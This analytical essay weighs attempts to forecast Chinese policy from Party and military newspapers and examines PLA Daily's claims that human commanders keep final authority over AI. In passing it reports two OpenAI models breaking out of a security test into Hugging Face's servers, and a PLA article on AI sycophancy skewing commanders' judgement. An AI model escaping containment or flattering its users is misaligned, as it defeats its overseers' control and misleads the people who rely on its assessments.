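Suppose, with invented numbers, that China changes a certain policy in 5 per cent of periods. A particular phrase appears before 80 per cent of those changes, but it also appears in 20 per cent of the periods when no change follows. In 1,000 periods there would be 50 changes, and the phrase would precede 40 of them. It would also turn up in 190 of the 950 quiet periods. An analyst who sees the phrase is therefore in one of 230 periods, only 40 of which lead to a change:

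P(change given phrase) = (0.80 × 0.05) ÷ (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.04 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 17 per cent

The phrase is still useful, since the chance of a change more than triples when it appears and falls to 10 in 770, or 1.3 per cent, when it doesn't. But if an analyst predicted a change every time the phrase appeared, about five in six of those predictions would be wrong. Overall, the analyst would be right in 800 of the 1,000 periods, compared with 950 for someone who never predicted a change. A change would be more likely than not after the phrase appeared only if the phrase occurred in fewer than about 4 per cent of quiet periods.

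The Taiwan result is weaker than the invented example, in which the odds of a change are 16 times higher with the phrase than without it. Wong found that the odds of escalation were 2.7 times as high after a one-unit rise in the threat score, and one unit is about half the score of the most threatening article in seven years. If escalations fell on 5 per cent of days (another invented number), a one-unit rise would lift the next day's chance to about 12 per cent. That would interest a military planner, but the chance of no escalation would still be about seven in eight.

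### Surprises on the front page

The Policy Change Index is the best-known attempt to predict Chinese policy from the People's Daily. It was built by the economist Julian TszKin Chan and Weifeng Zhong, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University. Their premise is that the Party uses the newspaper to prepare people for new policies, so the front page changes before the policy does. *Reading China* (Chan and Zhong, 2018) describes an imaginary reader who remembers every article from the past five years and can guess which new ones belong on the front page. If those guesses suddenly become much worse, or much better, the newspaper's priorities have probably changed.

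A neural network plays the part of this reader. For each quarter, it trains on articles from the preceding 20 quarters and learns to tell from an article's text, length and day of publication whether it ran on the front page. The researchers hold back a fifth of the articles from those five years to test it, and then apply it to the new quarter. They grade both results with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

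Precision is the share of articles the model assigns to the front page that really ran there, and recall is the share of real front-page articles that it finds. A simple percentage of correct answers would be useless. Only 11.8 per cent of the 1.9 million articles ran on the front page, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 88 per cent of the time. The index for a quarter s is the gap between the two grades, where T(s) is the five-year window before it:

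PCI(s) = |F1(T(s)) − F1(s)|

The index is the absolute difference between the model's scores on the old and new articles. If the model scores 0.70 on the old articles, the index is 0.15 whether it scores 0.55 or 0.85 on the new ones (invented figures). The index can therefore rise because the model does better, as it suddenly did in early 1993. Chan and Zhong explain that reformers and conservatives had been competing for years, so the model learned to expect articles on market reform on the front page but was often wrong. Once the reformers prevailed, it was usually right. In 2004 the index rose because a model trained on articles from years of market reform did worse when articles about rural support and social safety nets moved to the front page.

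A researcher can use the index without knowing Chinese, but it shows only that something is changing. To find out what, someone has to read a sample of the articles the model got wrong and sort them by topic, which requires the judgement the method was meant to avoid.

### Hits, misses and missing false alarms

Chan and Zhong tested the index against a chronology of turning points drawn from histories of China's economy. The chronology has twelve events in the 273 quarters from 1951 to early 2019, a base rate of 4.4 per cent. The index's record on nine of them is below.

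| Event | Index |
| --- | --- |
| Great Leap Forward, May 1958 | Rose months before |
| Cultural Revolution, May 1966 | No advance signal |
| Start of economic reform, December 1978 | Rose months before |
| Tiananmen protests and crackdown, June 1989 | No signal at all |
| Faster reform, November 1993 | Rose in early 1993 |
| Slower reform, October 2005 | Rose in 2004 |
| Stimulus package, November 2008 | No advance signal |
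| Revival of Maoism, April 2013, and renewed reform, November 2013 | Rose in early 2013 |

In the text, Chan and Zhong do not separately assess how the index did on the other three changes: the five-year plan of 1953, the change of leader in 1976 and the industrial policy of 2015. Their explanations for the misses are sensible. Mao planned the Cultural Revolution in secret, the stimulus was a response to a sudden financial crisis, and on 4 June 1989 the newspaper ran only one article about the crackdown, just over a hundred words long. The index can therefore work only for changes that China's leaders plan in advance and want to publicise.

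Chan and Zhong also say that the index has given no major false alarm, but nobody can check this because they don't set how high a rise must be to count as a signal, or how long before an event it may come. *Reading China* dates the rise before the 2005 slowdown to the first quarter of 2004, seven quarters before the event in the chronology, while *The “Value” of Propaganda* puts the lead at five quarters. If a lead of up to seven quarters is acceptable, 79 of the 273 quarters are close enough before some event to count, so a signal placed at random would succeed more than one time in four.

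The 1993 case raises a different doubt, because the index rose only in the first quarter of 1993, after the Party had endorsed the slogan "socialist market economy" in October 1992. The rise did precede the detailed reforms of November 1993, but anyone who had heard the slogan already knew that reform was coming. The index rose again in early 2018 and early 2019, but the chronology lists no events after 2015, so those signals are not evidence for or against the index.

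The back-test is not fully blind either, because the network's numerical representation of words comes from People's Daily text up to 2017. Even the model for the 1950s therefore contains information about how the newspaper used words decades later. Chan and Zhong acknowledge this and say that training on earlier text alone would have given poorer results. Versions with two-year and ten-year windows produced similar rises, which is reassuring. The code is available, but Chan and Zhong say they cannot release the newspaper data, so anyone without their own copy of the text can run the program only on simulated articles.

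### The index since publication

The project began making real forecasts once the index was public, and it claims two successes in the Mercatus Center's *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves*. In spring 2019, American commentators expected Beijing to make structural concessions in trade talks, but the index suggested that it would not, and the talks collapsed two weeks later. In 2020, the People's Daily began to emphasize China's military strength unusually heavily, and within months Chinese jets were crossing the median line of the Taiwan Strait and Chinese troops were confronting Indian soldiers on the border.

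The trade forecast was specific and went against expert opinion, so it deserves some credit, although a forecaster relying on base rates would also have predicted "no big change". The military forecast is too vague to score. Jets near Taiwan, harassment of ships in the South China Sea and a border fight with India all count in its favour, and it is hard to think of a year without any such incident. The project also chose these two successes itself, so they are weak evidence of its overall record.

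The end of China's zero-Covid policy in late 2022 challenges the premise that propaganda changes before policy more than it challenges the index itself. According to the China Leadership Monitor, an online journal on Chinese politics, Beijing fully mobilised its propaganda immediately after the reversal to change its earlier narrative. Sinocism's *China's Political Discourse December 2022* describes a run of People's Daily commentaries that month which presented the new approach as a continuation of the old one. If propaganda follows a decision, or denies that there has been one, a program that searches the newspaper for early signs of change will find few.

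The Policy Change Index's *All the Chinese President's Men* reports that the index was near its lowest level ever for the second quarter of 2024 and showed no sign of a major change. That is a clear prediction, but the newsletter adds that this may or may not be the calm before the storm, which removes most of the risk of being proved wrong.

For the project's Hong Kong forecast, Chan and Zhong (2020), in *Predicting Authoritarian Crackdowns*, trained a model to guess the date of each sentence in 155 People's Daily articles on the Tiananmen protests, published between 26 April 1989 and the crackdown on 4 June. They then ran the model on articles about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, which gave each day in 2019 an equivalent date in 1989. On 5 August and again in mid-November, the coverage matched that of 26 May 1989, nine days before the crackdown. On calmer days the equivalent date was earlier,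 such as 10 May for 3 August and 8 May after Beijing and Washington agreed in October to sign a trade deal. For the smaller Hong Kong protests of 2014, the equivalent date was never later than 17 May.

No Tiananmen-like crackdown came. Instead, on 30 June 2020, the Standing Committee of China's legislature passed a National Security Law with heavy penalties (Congressional-Executive Commission on China, *Rapid Deterioration of Human Rights in Hong Kong*, 2020). Quinn (2020), who interviewed Zhong for National Review, reports that the team did not specifically predict the law but did detect a change in the Party's language that April. So the model correctly indicated that Beijing's hostility was serious, but not the form it would take. Its scale was also misleading because it covers less than six weeks of 1989, so every reading seems close to a crackdown and no reading means that none will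 come. The researchers had only one past crackdown to learn from, and they say the measure is not a probability.

### Large language models as readers

Newer work uses large language models, which can answer a question about an article instead of counting its words. In *Predicting Taiwan Strait Crises Using Propaganda*, Hsu and Zhong (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rate People's Daily articles on matters such as China's attitude to Taiwan and the prospect of military activity. They added up the ratings each week and smoothed the totals over four weeks. They revised their questions until the ratings fitted the events of the 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis, and only then applied them to 2022–24. This is a better method than the other studies used, because the later years were not used for tuning.

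The results are mixed. The ratings moved most just before Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. They also moved clearly around President Lai Ching-te's inauguration in May 2024, whose date was known in advance. They barely reacted to the other three events, including the April 2023 meeting between Taiwan's president and Pelosi's successor, after which China held several days of military exercises. Hsu and Zhong treat the muted response as an accurate reflection of lower tension, but it would be a miss for anyone using the ratings to predict exercises. Hsu and Zhong report no hit rate or false alarm rate.

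The test years are also not fully unseen, because OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini on text up to October 2023, which includes plenty of news about Pelosi's visit and China's response. A model that recognises an article from July 2022 may rate it as more menacing because its training data covered what happened next. Researchers can avoid this by testing only on articles published after the training data ends, but that leaves few events for Taiwan.

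The same problem of reading backwards can arise without a leak. The project also uses language models to estimate from the People's Daily how close senior officials are to Xi. The Policy Change Index newsletter notes that the rating for Qin Gang, the foreign minister, began to fall in late June 2023, weeks before rumours of his removal. But a minister who stops appearing in public also stops appearing in the newspaper, so the rating may have recorded Qin's disappearance without predicting his dismissal.

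Most other recent work on Chinese official text measures trends rather than trying to forecast. Lim, Ito and Zhang (2025), in *Unpacking China's Wolf Warrior Diplomacy*, found that the tone of foreign ministry press conferences became significantly more negative from July 2019 and later moderated slightly. *Indexing China's Regime Politicization* (2025) uses two million People's Daily articles to show that Chinese public life has become more political again since 2013. Claims of prediction often come after the event. For example, the Pacific Forum (2025), a research institute in Honolulu, proposed a gauge of hostile narratives that it said would have warned of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

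Changes in the newspaper itself can also distort long-run measures. According to the Policy Change Index project, the People's Daily has carried less foreign news under Xi than before, so a fall in articles about a foreign issue may reflect a general editorial decision rather than a change in policy on that issue.

### Too few decisions to count

Even with 2,557 days of data, Wong's article leaves the rate of false alarms unknown. Chan and Zhong had twelve events in 68 years, too few to distinguish a good index from one that fit by chance. China has made perhaps a handful of public decisions on autonomous weapons in ten years, so it is easy to find a phrase that seems to predict them all. If there were five decisions, and each of the 1,160 candidate words in the Taiwan study had an even chance of appearing before any one of them, each word would have a 1 in 32 chance of preceding all five.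 About 36 words would then do so by chance.

The lack of outcome data is a bigger obstacle than the text. A news database can record the Chinese flights and exercises near Taiwan that journalists report, but not the secret orders behind China's operational position on autonomous weapons, so a model of that position would have no outcomes to train on.

The existing tools are also poorly suited to autonomous weapons. The front-page index picks up only issues important enough to change the layout of the People's Daily, which the wording of a Chinese working paper in Geneva is unlikely to do. A list of phrases about "consequences" doesn't help either. A researcher could build a new list around terms such as "human control" and apply it to PLA Daily to see which terms the military press repeats and when it started using them. But the researcher would still have no series of decisions to test the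 results against.

A study could get more decisions to test by pooling topics. China has taken positions on landmines, cluster munitions, space weapons and cyber operations as well as autonomous weapons, and together these might supply several dozen votes, signatures and refusals. The study could then measure what share of changes in official wording came before a change in behaviour. It would have to assume that Beijing signals in the same way about all these topics, and the early cases would come from a time when the PLA was much weaker and had different reasons to favour or oppose limits.

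## What the Party and military press say about AI and commanders

Lim's study of PLA Daily, published in August 2026, comes closest to a long-run count of Chinese military language on human control. Lim, who teaches international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, collected more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026, then narrowed them to about 57,000 that touched on AI, command or Party control. A program searched their full text for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as upholding the commander's authority if it explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander and not a machine, in words such as "the commander decides", "humans bear final responsibility" or "human-in-the-loop".

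Lim found 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025, and their message hardly varied. One writer in 2018 called the human the "leading factor" in war, and another in 2025 argued that AI cannot settle who holds command authority because only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war.

### Testing the rise from 45 to 153

PLA Daily also published much more about AI over those years, so the count would have grown even if its writers had not become more insistent.

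| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentioning AI, intelligentisation or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Asserting the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3-fold |

"Intelligentisation" is the PLA's word for building AI into every part of warfare. If the share had stayed at its 2018 level, the newspaper would have printed about 117 of these articles in 2025. So 72 of the 108 additional articles come from growth in AI coverage, and the other 36 from a greater tendency to mention the commander's authority. The 36 are uncertain, because if each AI article were an independent draw, a gap as large as the one between 4.7 and 6.1 per cent would appear by chance about one time in ten.

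A fairer comparison would leave out articles on subjects unrelated to who approves an attack, such as drones that carry food. Lim reports that the number of articles linking AI to command roughly tripled. The proportion of those articles making the assertion grew by only about an eighth, and since the tripling is approximate, the proportion may not have grown at all.

The evidence therefore supports a more modest claim than a 3.4-fold rise suggests, because PLA writers repeated the assurance about as often in 2025 as in 2018, relative to how much they wrote on AI and command. Lim is right that growing enthusiasm for AI did not crowd out the assurance, which it could easily have done. But the share would also stay steady if the assurance were a stock phrase that authors add whenever the subject comes up. About 94 per cent of the AI articles in 2025 did not contain it.

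The keyword counts have other limits. A search for "human-in-the-loop" will pick up an article about American policy, and perhaps one whose author expects armies to move people out of the loop. Lim notes that some articles cover all three degrees of human control. Such an article can support human authority in one sentence and more autonomous weapons in the next. The search can also miss articles that make the same point in other words. Lim presents the numbers as a measure of how often the newspaper frames the issue in a certain way, not as a close reading of each article. Another researcher could estimate the error by reading a random sample of perhaps 200 counted and 200 uncounted articles and reporting how many the program had misclassified.

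The count is also about commanders, not weapons. An author can write that the commander bears responsibility for an attack without saying whether a loitering munition may complete it after the radio link fails.

### Commitment and sincerity

Because PLA Daily prints only what the institution authorises, Lim treats the repetition as evidence of "institutional commitment", not of sincerity. "Commitment" is perhaps a little strong, because breaking a commitment normally has consequences, and nobody outside the PLA could tell if it broke this one. Authorising an article is also weaker than endorsing it. PLA Daily's "Military Forum" page, where officers and military scholars write on theory, has carried a column headed "contending views", and its contributors do disagree. The forum printed a warning that human supervision could weaken drastically, or disappear, as AI moved from tactics into strategic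 decisions (PLA Daily, 2020). A year later, an article in the forum called decisions based only on commanders' experience "dull and slow" (PLA Daily, 2021). It listed how long it took to find and strike a target in successive wars, from about three days in the 1991 Gulf War to ten minutes in Iraq in 2003 and almost no time in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020.

Editors approved both articles, so a single article is weak evidence of the PLA's line. That is a good reason to count articles, as Lim does, and to distrust anyone who quotes one striking sentence from the newspaper as Chinese doctrine.

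### Does the purge strain the message?

On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced an investigation into Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. According to Lim, they were the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience, and Liu's post had not been left vacant since the Cultural Revolution. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported that China dropped them from the state commission on 28 August. In September, The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reported that the Politburo had expelled them from the Party and the military.

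The damage extends below the commission. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent holders and nearly half have interim ones. Xi has begun to refill them. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that newly promoted full generals had taken over important commands by August, though many other senior posts still appeared to have acting or unconfirmed holders. Outsiders have to infer even who holds a post. The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) describes how insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing revealed who the new theatre commanders were.

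Lim sees a contradiction here, since the newspaper calls experienced commanders irreplaceable just as the army is running out of them. The argument draws on a March 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, in which Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. They concluded that China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may want AI decision-support systems to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. FPRI (2025), a think tank in Philadelphia, similarly thinks wargaming platforms and predictive models are meant to compensate for the PLA's lack of combat experience. Lim found almost no support for this idea in PLA Daily, so if Xi is replacing commanders' judgement with software, he is contradicting the position published in his own military newspaper.

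The procurement evidence and the newspaper's line may be easier to reconcile than this suggests. Most of the assurances Lim counted are about who makes the final decision and answers for it. An inexperienced general who always follows the software's advice still does both. These assurances don't require the commander to be competent or to have devised the plan, so Xi could rely heavily on AI to support weak commanders without PLA Daily having to change its line.

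The rise from 45 to 153 ends in 2025, before the investigation of Zhang and Liu, so it can't be a reaction to that investigation. A sharper test would compare the assertion's share before and after January 2026. Lim's articles run to June 2026, which would allow a first look, but the study's half-year figures cover discussions of data, not the commander's authority.

Those figures support the other half of Lim's argument, that frightened officers will feed AI bad information. About 340 articles linked AI to training data or data quality, including nine in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. The Chinese term for data fabrication appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the next six months. At the end of 2025 the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary regulations that warned against "fabricated training results". But Lim found no article whose author pointed out that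 a purge gives officers a reason to exaggerate their readiness, and that AI will then learn from their reports.

Lim admits that open sources can't explain the silence. Perhaps nobody in the institution has seen the connection, or perhaps nobody can print a criticism of Xi's campaign in the commission's own newspaper. Lim argues that the silence matters either way, because an army can't fix a problem it can't discuss. This overstates the press's role, since the PLA could also debate its data in internal documents. As Lim recognises, the data problem is also much smaller for autonomous weapons than for command software. A munition that identifies a radar from sensor data doesn't depend on readiness reports.

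### What PLA Daily's writers argued in 2026

Many of PLA Daily's recent articles are about how a commander can keep the final say and still lose control of the decision. On 9 June 2026 the newspaper warned about AI sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026), a South China Morning Post report, quotes the article's claim that the military dangers "far exceed those in daily life". The article's author worried about generative AI in command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming. A model might surround its user with an "information cocoon", distort assessments and ignore alternatives to confirm a choice the commander has already made.

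The warning concerns command, and it exposes a weakness in the assurance that a human decides. A commander who approves a plan because the software has flattered it is still formally in the loop. By Liu's account, the author blamed the way developers train models and the feedback that people give them. Lim found the newspaper willing to discuss technical causes of this kind, but subordinates' flattery of their superiors is a more delicate subject.

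In the autumn the People's Daily website reposted two more PLA Daily articles. *Grasping the Momentum of Military Intelligentisation* (2026), reposted on 24 October, opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that once armies use a technical advance, it changes how they fight almost by force, and often against their commanders' will. Engels meant that new weapons force armies to change their tactics, so the quotation is an argument for modernising quickly. Out of context, it could look like approval of machines that override commanders, but it is about military change in general and does not address who should approve an attack.

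The other repost, of 5 November, is PLA Daily's *Seeing Through the Uncertainty of Intelligentised Command* (2026). It opens by claiming that AI has made the battlefield more transparent without removing uncertainty from command. It argues that AI has instead hidden the uncertainty in every link of the command chain.

Two articles from late November are more enthusiastic. In *Understanding the Change in Ways of Thinking in Intelligentised War*, Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026) describe a shift from relying on the individual commander's brain to combining human and machine. Machines would do the calculating, while people concentrate on strategic judgement, creative thinking and weighing values. Zhang and Meng also want soldiers, drones, reconnaissance platforms and command posts to form a network of thinking "nodes" that observe and judge threats without waiting for instructions.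 If an enemy knocks out a command post, the other nodes could keep the basic cycle of operations going.

This is the closest any of these articles comes to discussing the case of the loitering munition with a jammed radio link. Zhang and Meng are writing about perception and judgement, though, and a drone that recognises a threat on its own is not necessarily permitted to fire at it. Still, their network would be of limited use in combat if every drone stopped as soon as it lost contact with headquarters.

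In *Striving to Be First on the Intelligentised Track*, Zhang Xicheng (2026) compares preparing for intelligentised war to an exam question that the PLA must answer before its rivals do. Zhang complains that some units have received new equipment but still plan and command from old experience and habit, and calls for people who understand both algorithms and tactics and for realistic training in which crewed and uncrewed forces work together. Zhang mentions algorithms that help allocate fire and unmanned systems that coordinate autonomously, but does not say that a commander must make the final decision. This omission is not unusual, since most PLA Daily articles on AI leave that assurance out.

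All these articles rank low as statements of the leadership's intentions. Liu calls the one on sycophancy an article, not an editorial or commentator article, and the two from late November carry their authors' names. An author's standing can add some weight. The translator of *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that one of the article's two authors, Hu Xiaofeng, was a major general, designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system, and received a merit citation signed by Xi. Hu's views on AI are therefore probably well informed and reach influential people, but the citation doesn't make them policy.

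### Xi's July session and the Qiushi essay

The most authoritative text of 2026 on AI in the Chinese military is Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). It covers a study session on military modernisation held on 30 July by the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body, where an officer from the Central Military Commission's strategic planning office lectured and Xi spoke. Leaders' remarks in an official release belong at the top of Godwin and Miller's ranking. Xi called for "enhancing military application of unmanned intelligent technologies" and for gradually building an intelligent military system. Xinhua reports no other remarks by him on AI. These remarks concern weapons and forces, and do not mention commanders' authority, the degree of autonomy, or human control.

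Xi talked about a different kind of control, the Party's control of the armed forces. Xinhua's Chinese release, *Xi Jinping Stresses at the 27th Politburo Study Session* (2026), puts Party leadership of the armed forces before combat capability and includes Xi's call for the gun to always obey the Party. The English version puts combat capability and unmanned technology first, mentions the Party's absolute leadership near the end, and omits the line about the gun. Read alone, it makes the session seem somewhat more technical and less political.

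An analyst can't cite Xi's July remarks as support for the phrase that PLA Daily repeats, because the summary of them omits it. The omission doesn't show that Xi has dropped the idea that commanders decide, since a summary of a few hundred words on the whole of military modernisation leaves out most things.

In November the Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026), which drew attention abroad for its language on AI escaping human control. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, they could develop goals that people did not expect and might threaten human survival. The byline gives no post or institution and may be a pen name. Because the essay appeared in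 Qiushi, it is much stronger evidence of Party thinking about AI than a signed article in PLA Daily, though weaker than a speech by Xi or a government white paper.

Most of the essay is about AI in general, including faked audio of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and the gap between rich and poor countries. One sentence in the list of risks is about weapons. In it, Qing Yuan writes that armies are deploying autonomous combat platforms faster, that AI command systems leave less time for decisions, and that an algorithm's misjudgement could escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan adds in the same sentence that existing international law is hard to apply to autonomous weapons and leaves a gap over responsibility for war crimes. This legal point bears most clearly on China's position, because a government that finds existing law inadequate has a reason to want new rules.

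But the essay's proposals suggest a slow approach to weapons. Qing Yuan asks for "long-term dialogue" on restricting autonomous weapons, and says distrust between major powers has made cooperation difficult in areas including the control of military AI. The essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Despite its passage about human survival, the essay as a whole gives little reason to expect Beijing to push hard for limits on military AI.

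Qing Yuan also uses "human control" in a broader sense than a commander's control over an attack. Qing Yuan wants AI to remain "always under human control", meaning that people can still restrain it. An army could meet that standard while using weapons that choose their own targets, as long as it could reliably switch them off.

The warning appeared on the journal's website before it appeared in print. In July, Zhong Yan's *Who Will Take the Blame for AI Possibly Getting Out of Control?* (2026) discussed an incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a security test and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It cited researchers who fear a loss of control and one, Yann LeCun, who thinks the fear exaggerated, but concluded that the risk was real. Four months later the journal itself carried the warning without a dissenting expert. Both texts contain the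 same sentence on building warning and emergency systems so that AI stays under human control. The sentence probably came from Xi's July speech to the World AI Conference, which both cite. Qiushi's *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), published on the website on 27 November, repeated the passage about human constraints, but it was an extract from the journal's essay and not a further signal.

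| Text, 2026 | Source | Main subject | On human authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politburo session, July | Xi, in a Xinhua release | Weapons and forces | The Party commands the army |
| Qiushi essay, November | The Party's theoretical journal | AI in general | AI must stay under human control |
| Sycophancy article, June | PLA Daily | Command | AI can distort a commander's judgement |
| Intelligentisation article, October | PLA Daily | Military change | New technology changes tactics against commanders' will |
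| Zhang and Meng, November | Two named authors in PLA Daily | Command | People keep strategic judgement |
| Zhang Xicheng, November | One named author in PLA Daily | Training and readiness | Nothing specific |

The two most authoritative texts are about the Party's control of the army and humanity's control of AI. The idea that a commander must make the final decision appears mainly in the military newspaper.

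### Policy, Party control or reassurance

The simplest explanation for the repeated phrase is that it describes policy. The message has been stable since 2018 and fits what outsiders know of PLA research. Chen, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*, another South China Morning Post report, describes a virtual commander that researchers at the National Defence University confined to laboratory war simulations, and states that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. This is a journalist's summary rather than a published regulation, but it agrees with the repeated phrase.

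As a policy, though, the phrase covers less than it seems to. In a PLA Daily (2023) forum article on teams of crewed and uncrewed platforms, the author complained that the uncrewed ones were not autonomous enough, and wanted them to keep formation, avoid threats and carry out orders from the crewed aircraft or vehicle with relative independence. This is consistent with the commander's final authority if "final" refers to the mission and not to each target. According to *Chinese Military Confirms the Leading Role of AI in Future Wars*, a Ukrainian news report (Sizov, 2026), a major general went further in August 2026, arguing in a PLA journal that AI should automate decisions in real time. If the phrase is policy, one would expect a more precise version to appear eventually, indicating which decisions a machine may take and who may authorise it.

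Another explanation is that the phrase protects the Party's control of the army. The Party can't discipline an algorithm the way it can a general, and a machine that decides for itself doesn't follow anyone's political instructions. Xi's July remarks show how much this kind of control matters. But Lim found that writers defend human command in operational terms, such as the battlefield and the chain of command, well over 20 times as often as in terms of Party leadership. PLA Daily constantly praises Party leadership, so it would have no reason to avoid the subject here. Lim warns against making too much of the ratio, because professional responsibility and Party control overlap in the PLA and operational language can serve political ends.

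The Party's interest could also favour AI. The procurement evidence suggests that a leader who distrusts generals may prefer software, which belongs to no faction and has no ambitions. Party control alone therefore doesn't explain the phrase very well.

The phrase may instead be meant to reassure, either foreigners or the PLA's own officers. Foreign media do notice it. On New Year's Eve 2024, a PLA Daily writer argued that AI should work by "enhancing rather than replacing human agency", and within two days The Star had covered the article in *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). But PLA Daily is a Chinese-language newspaper that military units must subscribe to, so it is an indirect way to reassure foreign governments. PLA officers are the likelier audience. They are learning to work with software that may make some of their skills obsolete,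 and Lim suggests that defending the commander's prerogatives also defends the professional officer corps.

The assertions can both reassure officers and state genuine policy, and this combination fits the evidence best. Protecting Party control is a plausible motive at the top, but the newspaper's wording supports it least. Dating the assertions in Lim's collection of articles by month could test these explanations further. Assertions meant for foreigners should become more common around UN meetings and summits, while those meant to protect Party control should increase during loyalty campaigns and appear beside references to Party committees. If the assertions appear only with articles on new command software, officers are probably both their authors and their audience.

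## Academic and professional military writing

PLA Daily has to suit readers from generals to squad members, so most of its articles are short and broad. Officers and scholars argue in more detail in journals, textbooks for senior commanders, and private meetings with foreign experts. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a review for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick (2024) notes that they have published thousands of commentaries, reports and articles, most in Chinese, that help show how China thinks about AI in war. The PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentised warfare, and Bresnick considers its definition of the term deliberately vague.

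### Weighing an author

Godwin and Miller's table of leaders and newspapers has no row for a professor or an engineer. An analyst has to look at the author's institution, the author's post and the publisher. For someone who wants to know the doctrinal position, a reasonable order from strongest to weakest is this:

| Kind of writing | What it is good evidence of | Main reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
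| Textbook from a top military institute | What senior officers learn | Describes options as well as policy |
| Serving general in a leading military journal | Ideas with backing inside the PLA | The author may want money or influence |
| Military academic or defence engineer | Technical problems | The author may know little of secret programmes |
| Civilian scholar in unofficial talks | Ideas that diplomats may hear | Little access to military information |
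| Retired officer speaking to foreigners | What a well-connected person may say aloud | No current authority |

Civilian scholars rank low here, but they reach policymakers. According to an article in War on the Rocks, they sit on advisory bodies, carry out commissioned studies and meet officials, and some think-tank staff brief the Politburo. Feng and He (2019), in *Why do Chinese IR scholars matter?*, argue that changes in how Beijing makes decisions have given scholars of international relations a distinctive role. Scholars are therefore worth reading, but an analyst can't tell from their access which of their many articles anyone in power has accepted.

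A scholar may publish an argument to test opinion on behalf of someone more senior. In 2003 Zheng Bijian, a veteran Party theorist, promoted the idea of China's "peaceful rise". Leaders were using the phrase within weeks, but by the summer of 2004 they had largely replaced it with "peaceful development". *China's Foreign Policy Debates*, a survey from the EU's security research institute (EUISS), treats "peaceful rise" as one of the main topics. Leaders' use of the phrase in January 2004 was therefore not a reliable sign of settled policy.

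Other authors are lobbying. In one article in Bresnick's collection, the vice chairman of an industry alliance for sensor makers complains that Chinese sensors are much worse than the best foreign ones, and concludes that the state should fund companies like those in the alliance. The complaint may be true, but the vice chairman has a commercial reason to make it.

Career motives are harder to detect. After Xi called for faster intelligentisation in 2017, an article on that theme was safe to publish and showed that its author was keeping up. A surge of such articles may therefore reflect what promotion committees like as much as what officers believe.

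### Textbooks

The best-known textbook is *The Science of Military Strategy*, a title that two institutions use. The Academy of Military Sciences published editions in 1987, 2001 and 2013, and the PLA's National Defence University revised its own version in 2017 and 2020. Large teams write these books; 35 scholars under a major general produced the 2013 edition.

That edition is the strongest argument for reading them. At the time, official PLA publications denied any offensive activity in computer networks, and one stated in 2013 that the Chinese military had never supported hacking. *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, notes that the textbook explicitly acknowledged China's network warfare forces. A future edition could similarly depart from the declared position on autonomous weapons, for example by discussing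 how units should use munitions that attack after losing contact with their operators.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chinese Military Strategy* warns against reading too much into single sentences, using the example of launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after sensors detect an incoming attack but before it lands. The 2013 book includes a statement that China "can" do this. Its intended readers, China's defence establishment and political leaders, already knew what "can" referred to, but a foreigner doesn't know whether it describes an existing capability, a future option or a standing permission. The people who wrote the book also explained that the academy does not announce military policy or the leadership's intentions. A statement that a drone "can" select its own targets would be just as ambiguous.

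The Chinese text of the 2001 book is a better guide to what officers learn than the English translation, which the academy had its own experts produce. In *The Science of Military Strategy*, a review of the translation, Erickson judges that the book reflects important policy trends, since its editors were two major generals who advised the Central Military Commission and the Politburo Standing Committee. But he also asks what message the PLA meant to send by making it available abroad.

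The PLA's strategy textbook reflected the change in doctrine on AI in its 2020 edition, three years after the change was public. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, considers that edition a decisive turn because it makes intelligentised warfare the dominant model of future conflict. The Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* also lists intelligentisation among the subjects on which it adds detail to the 2017 edition. At the 2017 Party congress, Xi had already told the PLA to speed up intelligentisation, and the 2019 defence white paper had taken up the theme.

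### What 130 journal articles contained

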